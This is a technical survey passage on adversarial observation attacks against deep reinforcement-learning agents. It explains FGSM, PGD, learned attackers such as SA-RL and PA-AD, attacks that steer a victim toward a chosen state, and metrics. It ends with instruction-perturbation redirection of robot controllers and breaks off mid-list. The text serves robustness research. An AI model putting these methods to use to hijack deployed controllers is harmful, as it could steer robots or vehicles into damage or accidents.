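# Targeted and untargeted observation attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents

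## Observation attacks and the meanings of "targeted"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such agents have learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, control robots and drive cars. In an observation attack, someone alters what the agent perceives after training, such as the pixels of a camera image or the numbers from a position sensor, without changing the world itself or the agent's parameters. The agent under attack is called the *victim*.

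Researchers have known since 2017 that observation attacks make agents fail. It is harder to say whether an attacker can make an agent do one particular thing, partly because researchers use "targeted" for attacks with quite different aims.

### States, actions and return

The standard description of the agent's situation is a *Markov decision process*. At each step t the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward r. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.) The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and training aims at the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

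G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

A *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value. Other methods, such as A3C and TRPO, train a network to output action probabilities directly.

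An agent seldom sees the whole state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), therefore uses a *partially observable* process, in which the agent acts on an observation that depends on the state. Many papers on attacks drop the distinction between state and observation and write s for whatever the network receives. The distinction does matter in one respect, which Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) pointed out in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*. An attacker who perturbs all four stacked frames is in effect editing the agent's memory. Since each frame stays in the stack for several steps, the attacker also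 perturbs the same frame several times and can exceed the stated limit on the perturbation. Hussenot and colleagues therefore perturbed only the newest frame.

### How a small change moves a network's output

An attacker who knows the internals of an image classifier can often change its answer by adding a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. The simplest method is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). For a linear function g(x) = w·x, where x consists of d numbers and the attacker may change each by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the output most is η = ε sign(w). It changes every number by ε in the direction that raises the output, for a total rise of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each change is tiny, but the effects add up because there are many changes and they all raise the output.

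An Atari agent's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. If the weights are all roughly equal in size, the aligned push moves the output about 290 times as far as typical uniform random noise within the same limit, because the random pushes mostly cancel.

Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough. The attacker replaces w by the gradient of a loss J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the answer to move away from:

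η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

For a classifier, y is the correct label. Policies have no correct labels, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set y to the action the policy preferred, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, they therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, without changing the agent.

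For the targeted variant the attacker picks the action a* that the victim should take, and moves the input so as to *lower* the loss for that action:

η = −ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, a*))

The targeted attack is harder than the untargeted one, even though their formulas look symmetrical. If the victim has six actions, the untargeted attacker succeeds when any of the other five overtakes the preferred one, while the targeted attacker needs one specific action to overtake all the rest. In their Atari tests, Hussenot and colleagues found that FGSM was good enough to stop a victim from taking its preferred action but too crude to make it take a given one.

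*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is less crude than FGSM. The attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, pulling the result back into the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, while Schott and colleagues estimate that PGD needs tens to hundreds of each. According to the review of earlier work in *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for such attacks, iterative methods often outperform single-step ones on agents too.

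The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), every pixel may change by up to ε. The ℓ₁ norm limits the total change across all pixels to ε, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

Huang and colleagues tested attacks under the maximum, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms, perturbing every frame seen by agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a saved copy of the perturbed picture would look exactly like the original. DQN agents were the most susceptible. In one Pong example, the ℓ₁ attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball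 and lost the point.

(Credit for being first varies. Schott and colleagues give it to Behzadan and Munir, who attacked DQN agents in the same year, while *RoAd-RL* credits Huang and colleagues with the first *systematic* demonstration.)

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the name *uniform attack* for an attack that perturbs the agent's observation at every step and computes each perturbation independently of the others. The attack is untargeted because it succeeds if the agent takes any wrong action.

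### The false state

The usual formal model is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. For each true state s, the attacker may show the victim any false state in a set B(s), normally the states within ε of s. The attacker's policy, ν(ŝ|s), picks a false state ŝ from that set. The victim chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In the paper's example, a car's GPS reading is wrong, so the car makes a turn that would have been safe at the reported position and hits a wall.

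From outside, victim and attacker together look like a single new policy. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, write it as

π∘ν(a|s) = Σ ν(ŝ|s) π(a|ŝ),

with the sum running over the false states ŝ. Suppose an agent at a fork turns left with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state, and the most misleading state in B(s) brings that down to 0.2. An attacker who always shows the misleading state gets 0.2. One who shows it half the time, and the truth otherwise, gets 0.55. Nothing gets the figure below 0.2, because the attacker can only select among responses that the victim already gives somewhere in B(s). Hence the importance of the *forceable actions* in a state, meaning those that some perturbation within the budget makes the victim take. If turning right is not forceable at the fork, then no amount of cleverness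 in ν will produce it there.

An observation attack can affect the environment only through the victim's choice of action. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same model, the attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards, so any loss must come from the agent choosing a poor action. (That model also excludes larger "semantic" changes to an image, such as those an attacker can make with a diffusion model, because they fall outside B(s).) Schott and colleagues contrast observation attacks with attacks on the dynamics, such as changing how the surrounding cars behave, where interference at a single step alters everything after it. A false observation has an effect only if it changes the victim's action. The victim then reaches a different state, where it sees and does other things, so perturbations *compound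 along trajectories*, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, unlike in ordinary supervised learning.

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example of how severe an observation attack can be. The attacker shows the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the other two. The policy that would be optimal without an attacker then picks the wrong action in every state and collects no reward. A random policy keeps all of its modest return, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

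### What the attacker knows about the victim

With *white-box* access, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. Papers differ on what *black-box* means. In Huang and colleagues' version, the attacker trains a separate agent on the same game, computes perturbations against that agent and uses them on the victim. These transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones, and even less when the two agents had learned by different algorithms, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games.

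Yamabe and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one that sees the victim's observations and actions, and a *no-box* attacker as one that sees only the observations. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has about as little information as the no-box attacker. It works from prerecorded demonstrations of the task, which need not come from the victim, without access to parameters or gradients and without extra queries.

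All these labels describe what the attacker knows about the victim. Under every one of them, even no-box, the attacker reads the current observation and replaces it before the victim acts. Outside a simulator, that access may well be harder to get than knowledge of the victim.

### Two questions behind one word

In image classification, "targeted" means that the attacker wants one specific wrong label. A classifier makes one prediction per image, but an agent acts hundreds or thousands of times in an episode, so an attack on it can be targeted in two senses. The attacker may force a particular action at each step, seek a particular outcome over the episode, or do both.

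Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack is the clearest case of an attack that targets a specific action but no specific outcome. The attacker strikes only when the victim strongly prefers one action over another, and computes a perturbation to make the victim take the action it ranks last. A classification researcher would call this targeted. But the objective that Lin and colleagues write down is to minimise the victim's return with a limited number of perturbed steps. In Pong, the attacker makes the paddle go down when it should go up so that the victim loses the point, but any other way of losing it would serve as well.

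Conversely, an attacker can target an outcome without specifying a target action for any step. The attacker writes a reward function for that outcome and uses a learning algorithm to find which false observations earn the reward.

Recent surveys draw part of this distinction. Schott and colleagues separate short-term objectives (how far the perturbed decision is from the original one, or how close it is to a target) from long-term objectives (reward over the whole episode), and allow targeted and untargeted versions of each. This classification is nearly right, but they count the enchanting attack as short-term and describe it as steering towards the worst state. In that attack, Lin and colleagues lure a victim to a chosen state after a set number of steps. Although each perturbation concerns only one step, the attacker plans over many steps and can choose any state as the target, good or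 bad.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify attacks first by what the attacker tampers with: states, rewards, actions or the model. They report that You and colleagues divide observation attacks into full-time untargeted, strategically timed untargeted, and targeted attacks. The timed attack is untargeted in its outcome, but the label omits that the attacker forces a particular action. Yamabe and colleagues classify attacks by outcome alone, as reward-minimising, enchanting or behaviour-targeted (making the victim imitate a policy the attacker chooses).

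The answers to both questions for each aim are below. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the attacker must keep steering.

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker optimises | Names an action at each attacked step? | Names an outcome for the episode? | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong action | Distance from the victim's preferred action | No | No | Uniform |
| Least-preferred action | Probability of the action the victim ranks last | Yes | No | Strategically timed |
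| Lowest return | The victim's expected return, downwards | Not in the aim itself | No | Return-minimising |
| Chosen state | Distance from a designated state after H steps | Yes, from a plan | Yes, a state | Enchanting |
| Chosen policy | Difference between π∘ν and the attacker's policy | Usually, that policy's action | Yes, a whole behaviour | Behaviour-targeted |
| Chosen reward | Expected total of a reward the attacker wrote | Not in the aim itself | Yes, whatever the reward describes | Target-reward |

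Mathematically, "lowest return" is a special case of "chosen reward", with the victim's own reward multiplied by −1. But a return-minimising attacker keeps the reward function the victim's designers chose and accepts whichever failure lowers the return most. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that receives a large penalty for accidents. Minimising its return means causing an accident at some point along the route. An attacker with an outcome in mind might make the car slow down at one specific crossing to create a traffic jam there, or bring it to a particular shop. Either might hardly change the car's return.

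### Measuring control

The most common measure is *return lost*, the unattacked victim's average return minus its average return under attack. It measures damage well but is a poor guide to how much control the attacker has. Hussenot and colleagues ran what they called "helpful" attacks, perturbing the observations of a DQN agent so that it would copy Rainbow, a stronger agent. On Space Invaders the victim's score rose almost to Rainbow's level, which made the return lost negative. The best scores came in episodes where more than 95% of the victim's actions were the ones the attacker wanted.

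The *action match rate* is the share of steps at which the victim takes the action the attacker wanted. The *target-reach rate* is the share of episodes that end in the outcome the attacker chose. A high match rate does not guarantee a high reach rate, since the few missed steps may be the ones that determine the outcome.

All three need the same two baselines. One is the unattacked victim. Two competent players of the same game will often choose the same move, so a victim might already agree with the attacker's policy at 50% of steps without an attack. A 60% match rate under attack would then be a gain of one in five of the steps where they had disagreed, which is much less alarming. The same problem arises with target states if the victim tends to pass through them anyway.

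The other baseline is random noise of equal size, which shows whether the perturbation's design matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical version, drawing each coordinate of the noise independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. This comparison slightly favors the attack, because FGSM generally changes every coordinate by the full ε, while uniform noise changes each by half that on average. When the goal is only to do damage, the attack usually beats noise by a wide margin. On Pong, Kos and Song reported in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) that FGSM perturbations were orders of magnitude more effective than noise.

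An attack aimed at a chosen outcome can do little better than random noise. In Yamabe and colleagues' simulated robot task of pressing a handle from the side, a white-box attacker used PGD against a victim trained to pull the handle. The victim earned 1,994 points on the attacker's task under this attack and 1,865 under random noise, compared with 4,546 for an agent trained to do the task.

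## Why the most damaging attack has to choose the victim's actions

An attacker can use FGSM or PGD to change the victim's next action, but neither method helps choose which action to aim for. That choice matters a great deal over a whole episode, because each action leads to a different next state with different opportunities to attack. The attacker therefore faces a decision problem over many steps, with the same mathematical form as the victim's.

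### The victim as part of the attacker's environment

The attacker's problem is itself a Markov decision process. The state is the true state s. The attacker's action is the false state ŝ that it shows the victim, chosen from the permitted set B(s). Since the victim's policy never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as one more part of the environment, like the physics of a simulator or the rules of a game. When the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

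p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a),

with the sum running over the victim's actions a. The false state goes into the victim's policy, and the true state goes into the dynamics.

In the earlier fork example, the attacker acts by choosing which state to show the victim. Showing the true state leads the victim down the left-hand road nine times in ten, and showing the most misleading state does so twice in ten.

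To find the most damaging attack, one gives the attacker a reward of −r whenever the victim receives r, and a prohibitive penalty for showing a state outside B(s). Zhang and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper on the state-adversarial model that, if the victim acts only on its current observation, the attacker's best policy under these rewards is the worst attack the victim can suffer. By standard theory, at least one best policy always shows the same false state for a given true state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising or remembering earlier steps. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for such a policy.

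The formula for p̂ contains no reward, so the attacker can replace −r with any other reward without changing the rest of the problem. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacker's reward as a function g(s,a,r) of the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. Setting g = −r gives the return-minimising attack. Setting g = 1 when the victim's action matches a policy the attacker has chosen, and 0 otherwise, gives a behaviour-targeted attack. An attacker who wants the victim in a certain place can make g high there. Return minimisation probably owes its prominence to its use as a worst-case test.

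The attacker also picks its own discount factor, which *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats as a "soft horizon" for attacks that bring a control system to a chosen state. That paper also describes two extreme cases. If one step is enough to reach the target, the attack is an ordinary adversarial example. If the attacker could force every action, planning would mean finding the shortest path through the victim's possible states. Most observation attacks lie between these extremes because the attacker can force only some actions in each state.

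### What the best attack costs to compute

McMahan and colleagues let the attacker tamper with the true state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order, within each step. They treat these as four separate decisions, each discounted by γ^¼, so that the four together give the usual discount of γ per step. In an observation attack, the attacker can change only the observation.

They prove that an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the best observation attack in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker without that knowledge can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions. Both results hold for every g, so by this measure a targeted attack is no harder to compute than a return-minimising one. But computing even an approximately best defence is NP-hard, so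 no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.

Even the best observation attack can still do much less damage than direct control of the victim's actions, as McMahan and colleagues' own test shows. The victim crosses a 10 × 10 grid in 20 steps, losing 20 points each time it enters a lava cell and earning 1 point for each step at the goal. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker may interfere only in two corner regions. The best observation attack there lowered the score to −100, but an attacker who could overwrite the victim's actions in the same regions lowered it to −160. The difference equals three lava penalties and must come from actions that no false observation would make this victim take.

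Polynomial time is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the size of the problem includes the number of possible states and observations. The grid has only 100 cells, but an Atari agent's input has 28,224 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. McMahan and colleagues partly solve this. If both the environment and the victim's policy are linear in some set of features, the amount of computation depends on the number of features instead. The formula for p̂ multiplies the policy by the dynamics, which would make the problem quadratic, but splitting each step into separate decisions keeps it linear. Deep networks are generally not linear in such features.

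In practice, attackers train a neural network and give up the guarantee. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with an attack now known as SA-RL. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the budget. The victim then acts on the perturbed observation. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the attacker's network using the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker must be able to run the victim many times, but doesn't need access to its parameters or gradients.

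Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The average return of Ant, a four-legged robot, fell from 5,687 to −872, and that of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 7,117 to −660. The strongest earlier attack had made these robots stop moving, which still earned a little reward, whereas SA-RL made them run backwards. Running backwards gave the lowest return because the robots earn reward for forward speed, but nobody had specified it as a goal.

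*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses SA-RL as one of three state-of-the-art attacks. SA-RL has to train a new attacker for each victim, and the result is sensitive to the training settings. The victim's score under a learned attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case score, since a better-tuned attacker might lower it further.

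### Disturbing the victim is not enough

Simpler attacks skip the planning and just make the victim act differently from usual. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such attacks miss. They sort attacks that compute a fresh perturbation at each step into three classes:

- An *always-on untargeted* attack perturbs every observation so as to move the victim away from its usual action.
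- A *timed untargeted* attack does the same at selected steps and leaves the other observations alone.
- A *targeted* attack specifies what the victim should do at each step, and perturbs the observation to bring the victim's response as close to that as possible.

"Untargeted" and "targeted" refer here to single actions. All the attacks in the paper are meant to minimize the episode's return, and none targets a specific outcome beyond that.

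A common always-on attack is the *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack, which makes the victim's response differ as much as possible from its response to the true observation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that MAD does not factor in reward or safety cost.

Qiaoben and colleagues use a small gridworld to prove that an always-on untargeted attack can miss the worst outcome. One exit gives the victim +1, another gives −1, and either ends the episode. The best path passes through a certain cell and leaves it by moving right. Because of the obstacles, so does every path to the −1 exit. An always-on untargeted attack makes the victim less likely to take its normal action, which in that cell is moving right. This keeps the victim away from both exits, and a victim that never moves right there ends with 0. The most damaging attack lets the victim move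 right, then misleads it into taking the −1 exit.

A timed attack can avoid this mistake by doing nothing at the shared cell, but Qiaoben and colleagues demonstrate another weakness with a second grid. Suppose the best action in some cell is to go right, and the untargeted perturbation makes the victim go down instead. The timed attacker can choose only between right and down, because it controls when to perturb the victim but not which wrong action the victim takes. If the −1 exit lies in another direction, neither choice leads there. If the perturbation did send the victim in that direction, one could build a grid with the penalty elsewhere.

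Both arguments show that such environments are possible, but leave open whether Pong or a walking robot is one of them. Qiaoben and colleagues go further and argue that targeted attacks can produce every policy that untargeted attacks can, as well as others. But their proof puts no limit on the perturbation, so the attacker can force any action. Under a tight limit, a perturbation aimed at one particular action may fail to change the victim's choice, even when an untargeted one would have caused some other mistake.

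The attacker also needs a way to choose which action to specify. Earlier targeted attacks mostly chose the action with the lowest Q-value. A Q-value estimates the return from an action if the victim behaves normally from the next step on, which it won't under a continuing attack. Moving a car onto the hard shoulder does little harm if it drives normally afterwards, but a great deal if the next false observation sends it into the ditch. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore value each action as if the victim will follow the worst possible policy afterwards.

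Their attack has two stages:

1. The attacker trains an agent of its own in the same environment, with the sign of the reward reversed. The result is a "deceptive policy" that does the task as badly as possible.
2. At each step of the victim's episode, the attacker works out what the deceptive policy would do in the true state. It then uses PGD to find the perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to the deceptive policy's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

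In effect, the victim imitates a policy meant to do badly at the task. The first stage takes relatively little training on Atari, where the deceptive policies needed 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims.

The table gives Qiaoben and colleagues' average returns over 50 episodes for four MuJoCo robots trained with PPO. The untargeted attack is MAD.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Always-on untargeted | SA-RL | Two-stage |
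|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

The untargeted attack does far more harm than noise, and the attacks that account for what happens later usually do far more harm than the untargeted attack. SA-RL is still the strongest attack on HalfCheetah.

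In Atari tests of only five episodes each, the two-stage attack cut a DQN agent's average score on Qbert from 9,402 to 14, while the best untargeted attack cut it to 210. On Space Invaders, the average score was 509 without an attack, 80 under the best untargeted attack and 0 under the two-stage attack. The corresponding scores on BeamRider were 2,252, 189 and 7. On Pong, both attacks cut the score to −21, the lowest the game allows, so that result doesn't show which attack is stronger.

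Those figures depend on PGD. When the attackers used FGSM on BeamRider, the two-stage attack left the DQN agent with 308 points, while the best untargeted attack left it with only 189. Choosing a better target action didn't help when the perturbation was too crude to make the agent take it. Against PPO agents on Space Invaders, the two-stage attack was only negligibly more damaging even with PGD, leaving them with 166 points against 172 for the untargeted attack.

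The two-stage attack also has a weakness, because the attacker trains the deceptive policy without the victim, and the policy may rely on actions that the victim can't be made to take. Qiaoben and colleagues' guarantee that their attack beats a given rival holds only if the victim imitates the deceptive policy closely enough, and the imitation must be closer when later rewards count for more.

### Learning which action to force

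In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) let the attacker learn its target actions with the victim present. They noted that SA-RL has to learn perturbations with as many numbers as the observation, which on Atari means whole images. With the training they gave it, SA-RL learned almost nothing on Atari. In RoadRunner, a DQN agent scored 46,278 without an attack, 44,725 under random noise and 43,615 under SA-RL. But a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, which are much easier to search than images.

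The PA-AD attack has two parts, a "director" and an "actor". The director is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that observes the true state and selects an action for the victim to take. The actor, which requires no training, searches within the budget for the false state that makes the victim favor that action over any other by the largest margin. The victim then acts, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

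Some victims draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. For these, the director instead chooses a direction of change, such as "more left, less right", expressed as numbers that sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. The actor pushes the victim's probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that always pushing this far does not reduce the damage the attacker can do, since at least one of the most damaging policies always lies on the outer boundary of those the attacker can produce. The best director therefore yields the most damaging attack if the actor solves its search exactly, though in practice the actor finds an approximate solution.

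PA-AD is thus targeted at the level of actions but untargeted at the level of outcomes. For a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, the actor's task is the same as forcing one specific wrong label on an image classifier. But the director chooses actions only to lower the return, and it will switch to a different one whenever that does more damage. It also has an advantage over a deceptive policy trained separately, because when it chooses an action that the actor can't force, it learns from what the victim does instead.

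With a pixel budget of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, PA-AD reduced the RoadRunner score to 0, while the always-on untargeted attack of Huang and colleagues left it at 17,012. On Pong, a budget of 0.0002 was enough to turn a perfect score of 21 into −21. These scores are averages over 1,000 episodes. PA-AD did the most damage in every Atari test, though sometimes by very little. On Seaquest, it left the DQN agent with 2,304 points, while an untargeted attack with a better optimiser left it with 2,337.

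In MuJoCo's Ant, PA-AD reduced the agent's return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL. PA-AD also did more damage on Hopper and Walker2d, but SA-RL again did more on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. Sun and colleagues attribute the large gap on Ant to its 111-number state, which makes SA-RL's search harder. HalfCheetah's state has only 17 numbers, but so does Walker2d's, so state size can't be the whole explanation.

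SA-RL's wins on HalfCheetah are consistent with the need to choose the victim's actions. SA-RL doesn't specify a target action, but in learning which perturbations are damaging, the attacker also learns which actions are damaging.

The same two steps work against a team of agents. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a learned policy picks one agent and a harmful action for it, and the attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take that action.

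### Where the victim ends up

A return-minimising attacker chooses the victim's actions but not where the victim ends up, which depends on the reward function, the dynamics and the actions the attacker can force. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack does more damage when it *disperses* the victim, spreading its visits over more states, which makes it harder for the victim to keep to a good policy.

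The STAR attack concentrates the perturbation on the sensor readings that matter most, such as a walking robot's body orientation and front-leg positions. In 20 episodes on each of two simulated four-legged robots, it reduced the average reward by 33.9% and 45.4%. The best competing attack reduced it by 28.4% and 38.2%, and random noise reduced it by about 1.5%.

STAR is evidently a strong attack, but the case for dispersion is weak. It relies on a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for an attack to succeed. This condition is supposed to be easier to meet when the victim doesn't spend much of its time in any single state. As printed, however, it can hold only if the attack changes nothing. One side of the condition adds up, over all actions, the differences between the victim's probabilities with and without the attack, and this total is always zero because both sets of probabilities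 sum to one.

The training objective doesn't reward dispersion either. Its extra terms make the perturbations and the victim's actions more predictable, but they don't directly address the spread of visited states. The experiments measured reward, speed and falls, but not that spread.

There is also a clear counterexample in the SA-RL paper by Zhang and colleagues. Their victim moves around a small grid, earning 1 point at the goal and losing 1 each time it enters a trap. The attacker may shift its reported position by one cell. Under the optimal attack, the victim walks into a trap again and again. The attack concentrates the victim because returning to the trap is the worst thing available. (This victim uses a lookup table and no neural network, so the weakness doesn't come from a network's sensitivity to small changes.)

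An attack that minimises return may spread the victim's visits across many states or concentrate them in a few, depending on where the rewards are low. To steer the victim to a chosen state, the attacker has to narrow the range of states the victim could be in until it is almost certain to be in the target state at the right moment. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) control the distribution of visited states during training for this purpose in *RAT*, an attack that induces chosen behaviours. They argue that reward reduction alone is a poor guide when the attacker needs precise control over behaviour.

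Whether anyone can predict where an untargeted attack will leave the victim therefore depends on the task. For MAD, even knowing the victim's reward function doesn't help, because the attack ignores it. For a return-minimising attack, the outcome is easy to predict when one reachable outcome is much worse than all the others, as running backwards is for Ant, but hard to predict when many are about equally bad. If a grid has two traps at the same distance with the same penalty, leading the victim to either one lowers the return by the same amount. Training could produce an attack that leads to either trap, and a second run could produce one that leads to the other. An attacker who wants the victim to reach a particular trap has to specify it in the attack's reward.

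## How control changes over long horizons, in theory

Some targeted attacks weaken as the horizon H grows. The attacker has to keep steering the victim until it reaches one particular trap, and every extra step gives the victim another chance to deviate. Whether an attack weakens also depends on which actions the attacker can force, whether the attacker responds when the victim deviates, and whether the victim can then return to a path that leads to the trap.

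### Scripts, replanning and accidents

A few made-up examples separate these effects. Their probabilities are illustrations and don't describe any tested agent.

Suppose an attacker scripts every action the victim must take in advance and can force each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. This attack is *open-loop* because the attacker follows the script whatever happens. The whole script succeeds with probability 0.95^H over H steps, which is 0.60 for 10 steps, 0.13 for 40 and 0.002 for 120. Raising the probability per action to 0.99 slows the decline, but a 120-step script still fails 70% of the time.

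This calculation assumes that a single miss makes the attack fail. A *closed-loop* attacker instead observes the state the victim has reached and replans from there. For example, a victim might start 10 cells from the target on an endless line of cells and, at each step, move one cell toward the target with probability p and one cell away otherwise. With p = 0.6, the attacker has much weaker control over single actions than the scripted attacker had, yet the victim is certain to reach the target eventually. It gains an average of 0.2 cells per step, so the mean trip takes 50 steps, with a standard deviation of about 35. A fixed script of ten moves toward the target would succeed with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006.

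With p = 0.45, the victim drifts away from the target, and the chance that it ever arrives is (0.45/0.55)^10, or 0.13. The victim's prospects change abruptly at p = 0.5, and the change matters more the further away the target is. If the target is 100 cells away, a victim with p = 0.6 is still certain to reach it, in 500 steps on average. With p = 0.45, the chance is about two in a billion. An attacker who achieves p = 0.6 therefore only has to wait longer when the target is further away, although a real episode may end before the victim arrives.

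If each step also carries a 1% risk of an irreversible mishap, such as a robot dropping and breaking the object it carries, the victim survives 50 steps with probability 0.61. With p = 0.6, its exact chance of reaching a target 10 cells away before a mishap is slightly higher, at 0.64, because the trip often takes fewer than 50 steps. For the target 100 cells away, the chance falls to about 0.01. Irreversible mishaps therefore restore the exponential decline that replanning had removed.

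Irreversibility can also help the attacker, because the attack then needs to succeed only once. Suppose a victim stands beside a one-way door and never goes through it by choice. If the attacker can force it through with probability 0.01 at each step, the probability that it has gone through is 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.33 after 40 and 0.70 after 120. In this case, a longer horizon gives the attacker more control.

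These examples all assume that each attempt to force an action succeeds or fails independently at random. This is often untrue of real victims. A DQN agent responds the same way whenever it sees the same observation, so if the attacker can't force a move toward the target in some cell, the attempt fails there on every visit. On a line, one such cell between the victim and the target blocks the attack permanently, even if the attacker can force the right move in every other cell. On a grid, the attacker may be able to steer the victim around it. An average success rate per step doesn't distinguish these cases. The attacker needs a connected route of forceable actions, or a victim that acts randomly enough to get past the cells where the right move can't be forced.

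The line example also understates the value of feedback, since the right move there is always the same and replanning changes nothing. In a maze, a missed turn changes which action is right. An open-loop attacker would then force the wrong actions, and perturbations prepared for the expected observations might not work on the actual ones.

Research on robots that are not under attack gives some evidence on how often to replan. Many controllers trained from demonstrations predict a short sequence of actions and carry out part of it before observing again, sometimes for as long as a second. This had seemed to improve their performance. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, traced most of the benefit to the controllers' lack of memory. Human demonstrators rely on memory, while the controllers usually see only the last frame or two. When the demonstrations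 came from an automated expert that used only the current state, success on four simulated tasks generally fell the longer the robot acted without a new observation, and replanning after every action worked best. Controllers with a long enough memory also did best when they replanned constantly.

An observation attacker who reads the true state resembles the automated expert, because the best attack on a victim without memory needs only the current state. Replanning at every step should have no drawback for such an attacker except the extra computation.

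### How far small mismatches can carry the victim

In the examples above, an action either succeeds or fails, but a robot's actions are usually continuous, and an attacked robot may do almost what the attacker wanted at every step. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how far these small differences can take the robot from the attacker's intended path. They study robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. Their attacker changes a few characters of the instruction before the episode starts, but not the images. The derivation uses only the resulting actions, so it also applies to a victim misled by false observations.

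Let u* be a *reference controller* that would bring the robot to the attacker's goal. After k decisions the attacked robot is in state s_k, while a robot under the reference controller would be in state s*_k. The distance between the two states is δ_k. The *mismatch* ε_k is the difference between the action that the attacked robot takes in s_k and the action that the reference controller would take in that same state. Three constants describe how differences spread:

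- L_s limits how much a difference in state can grow in one step if the actions are the same.
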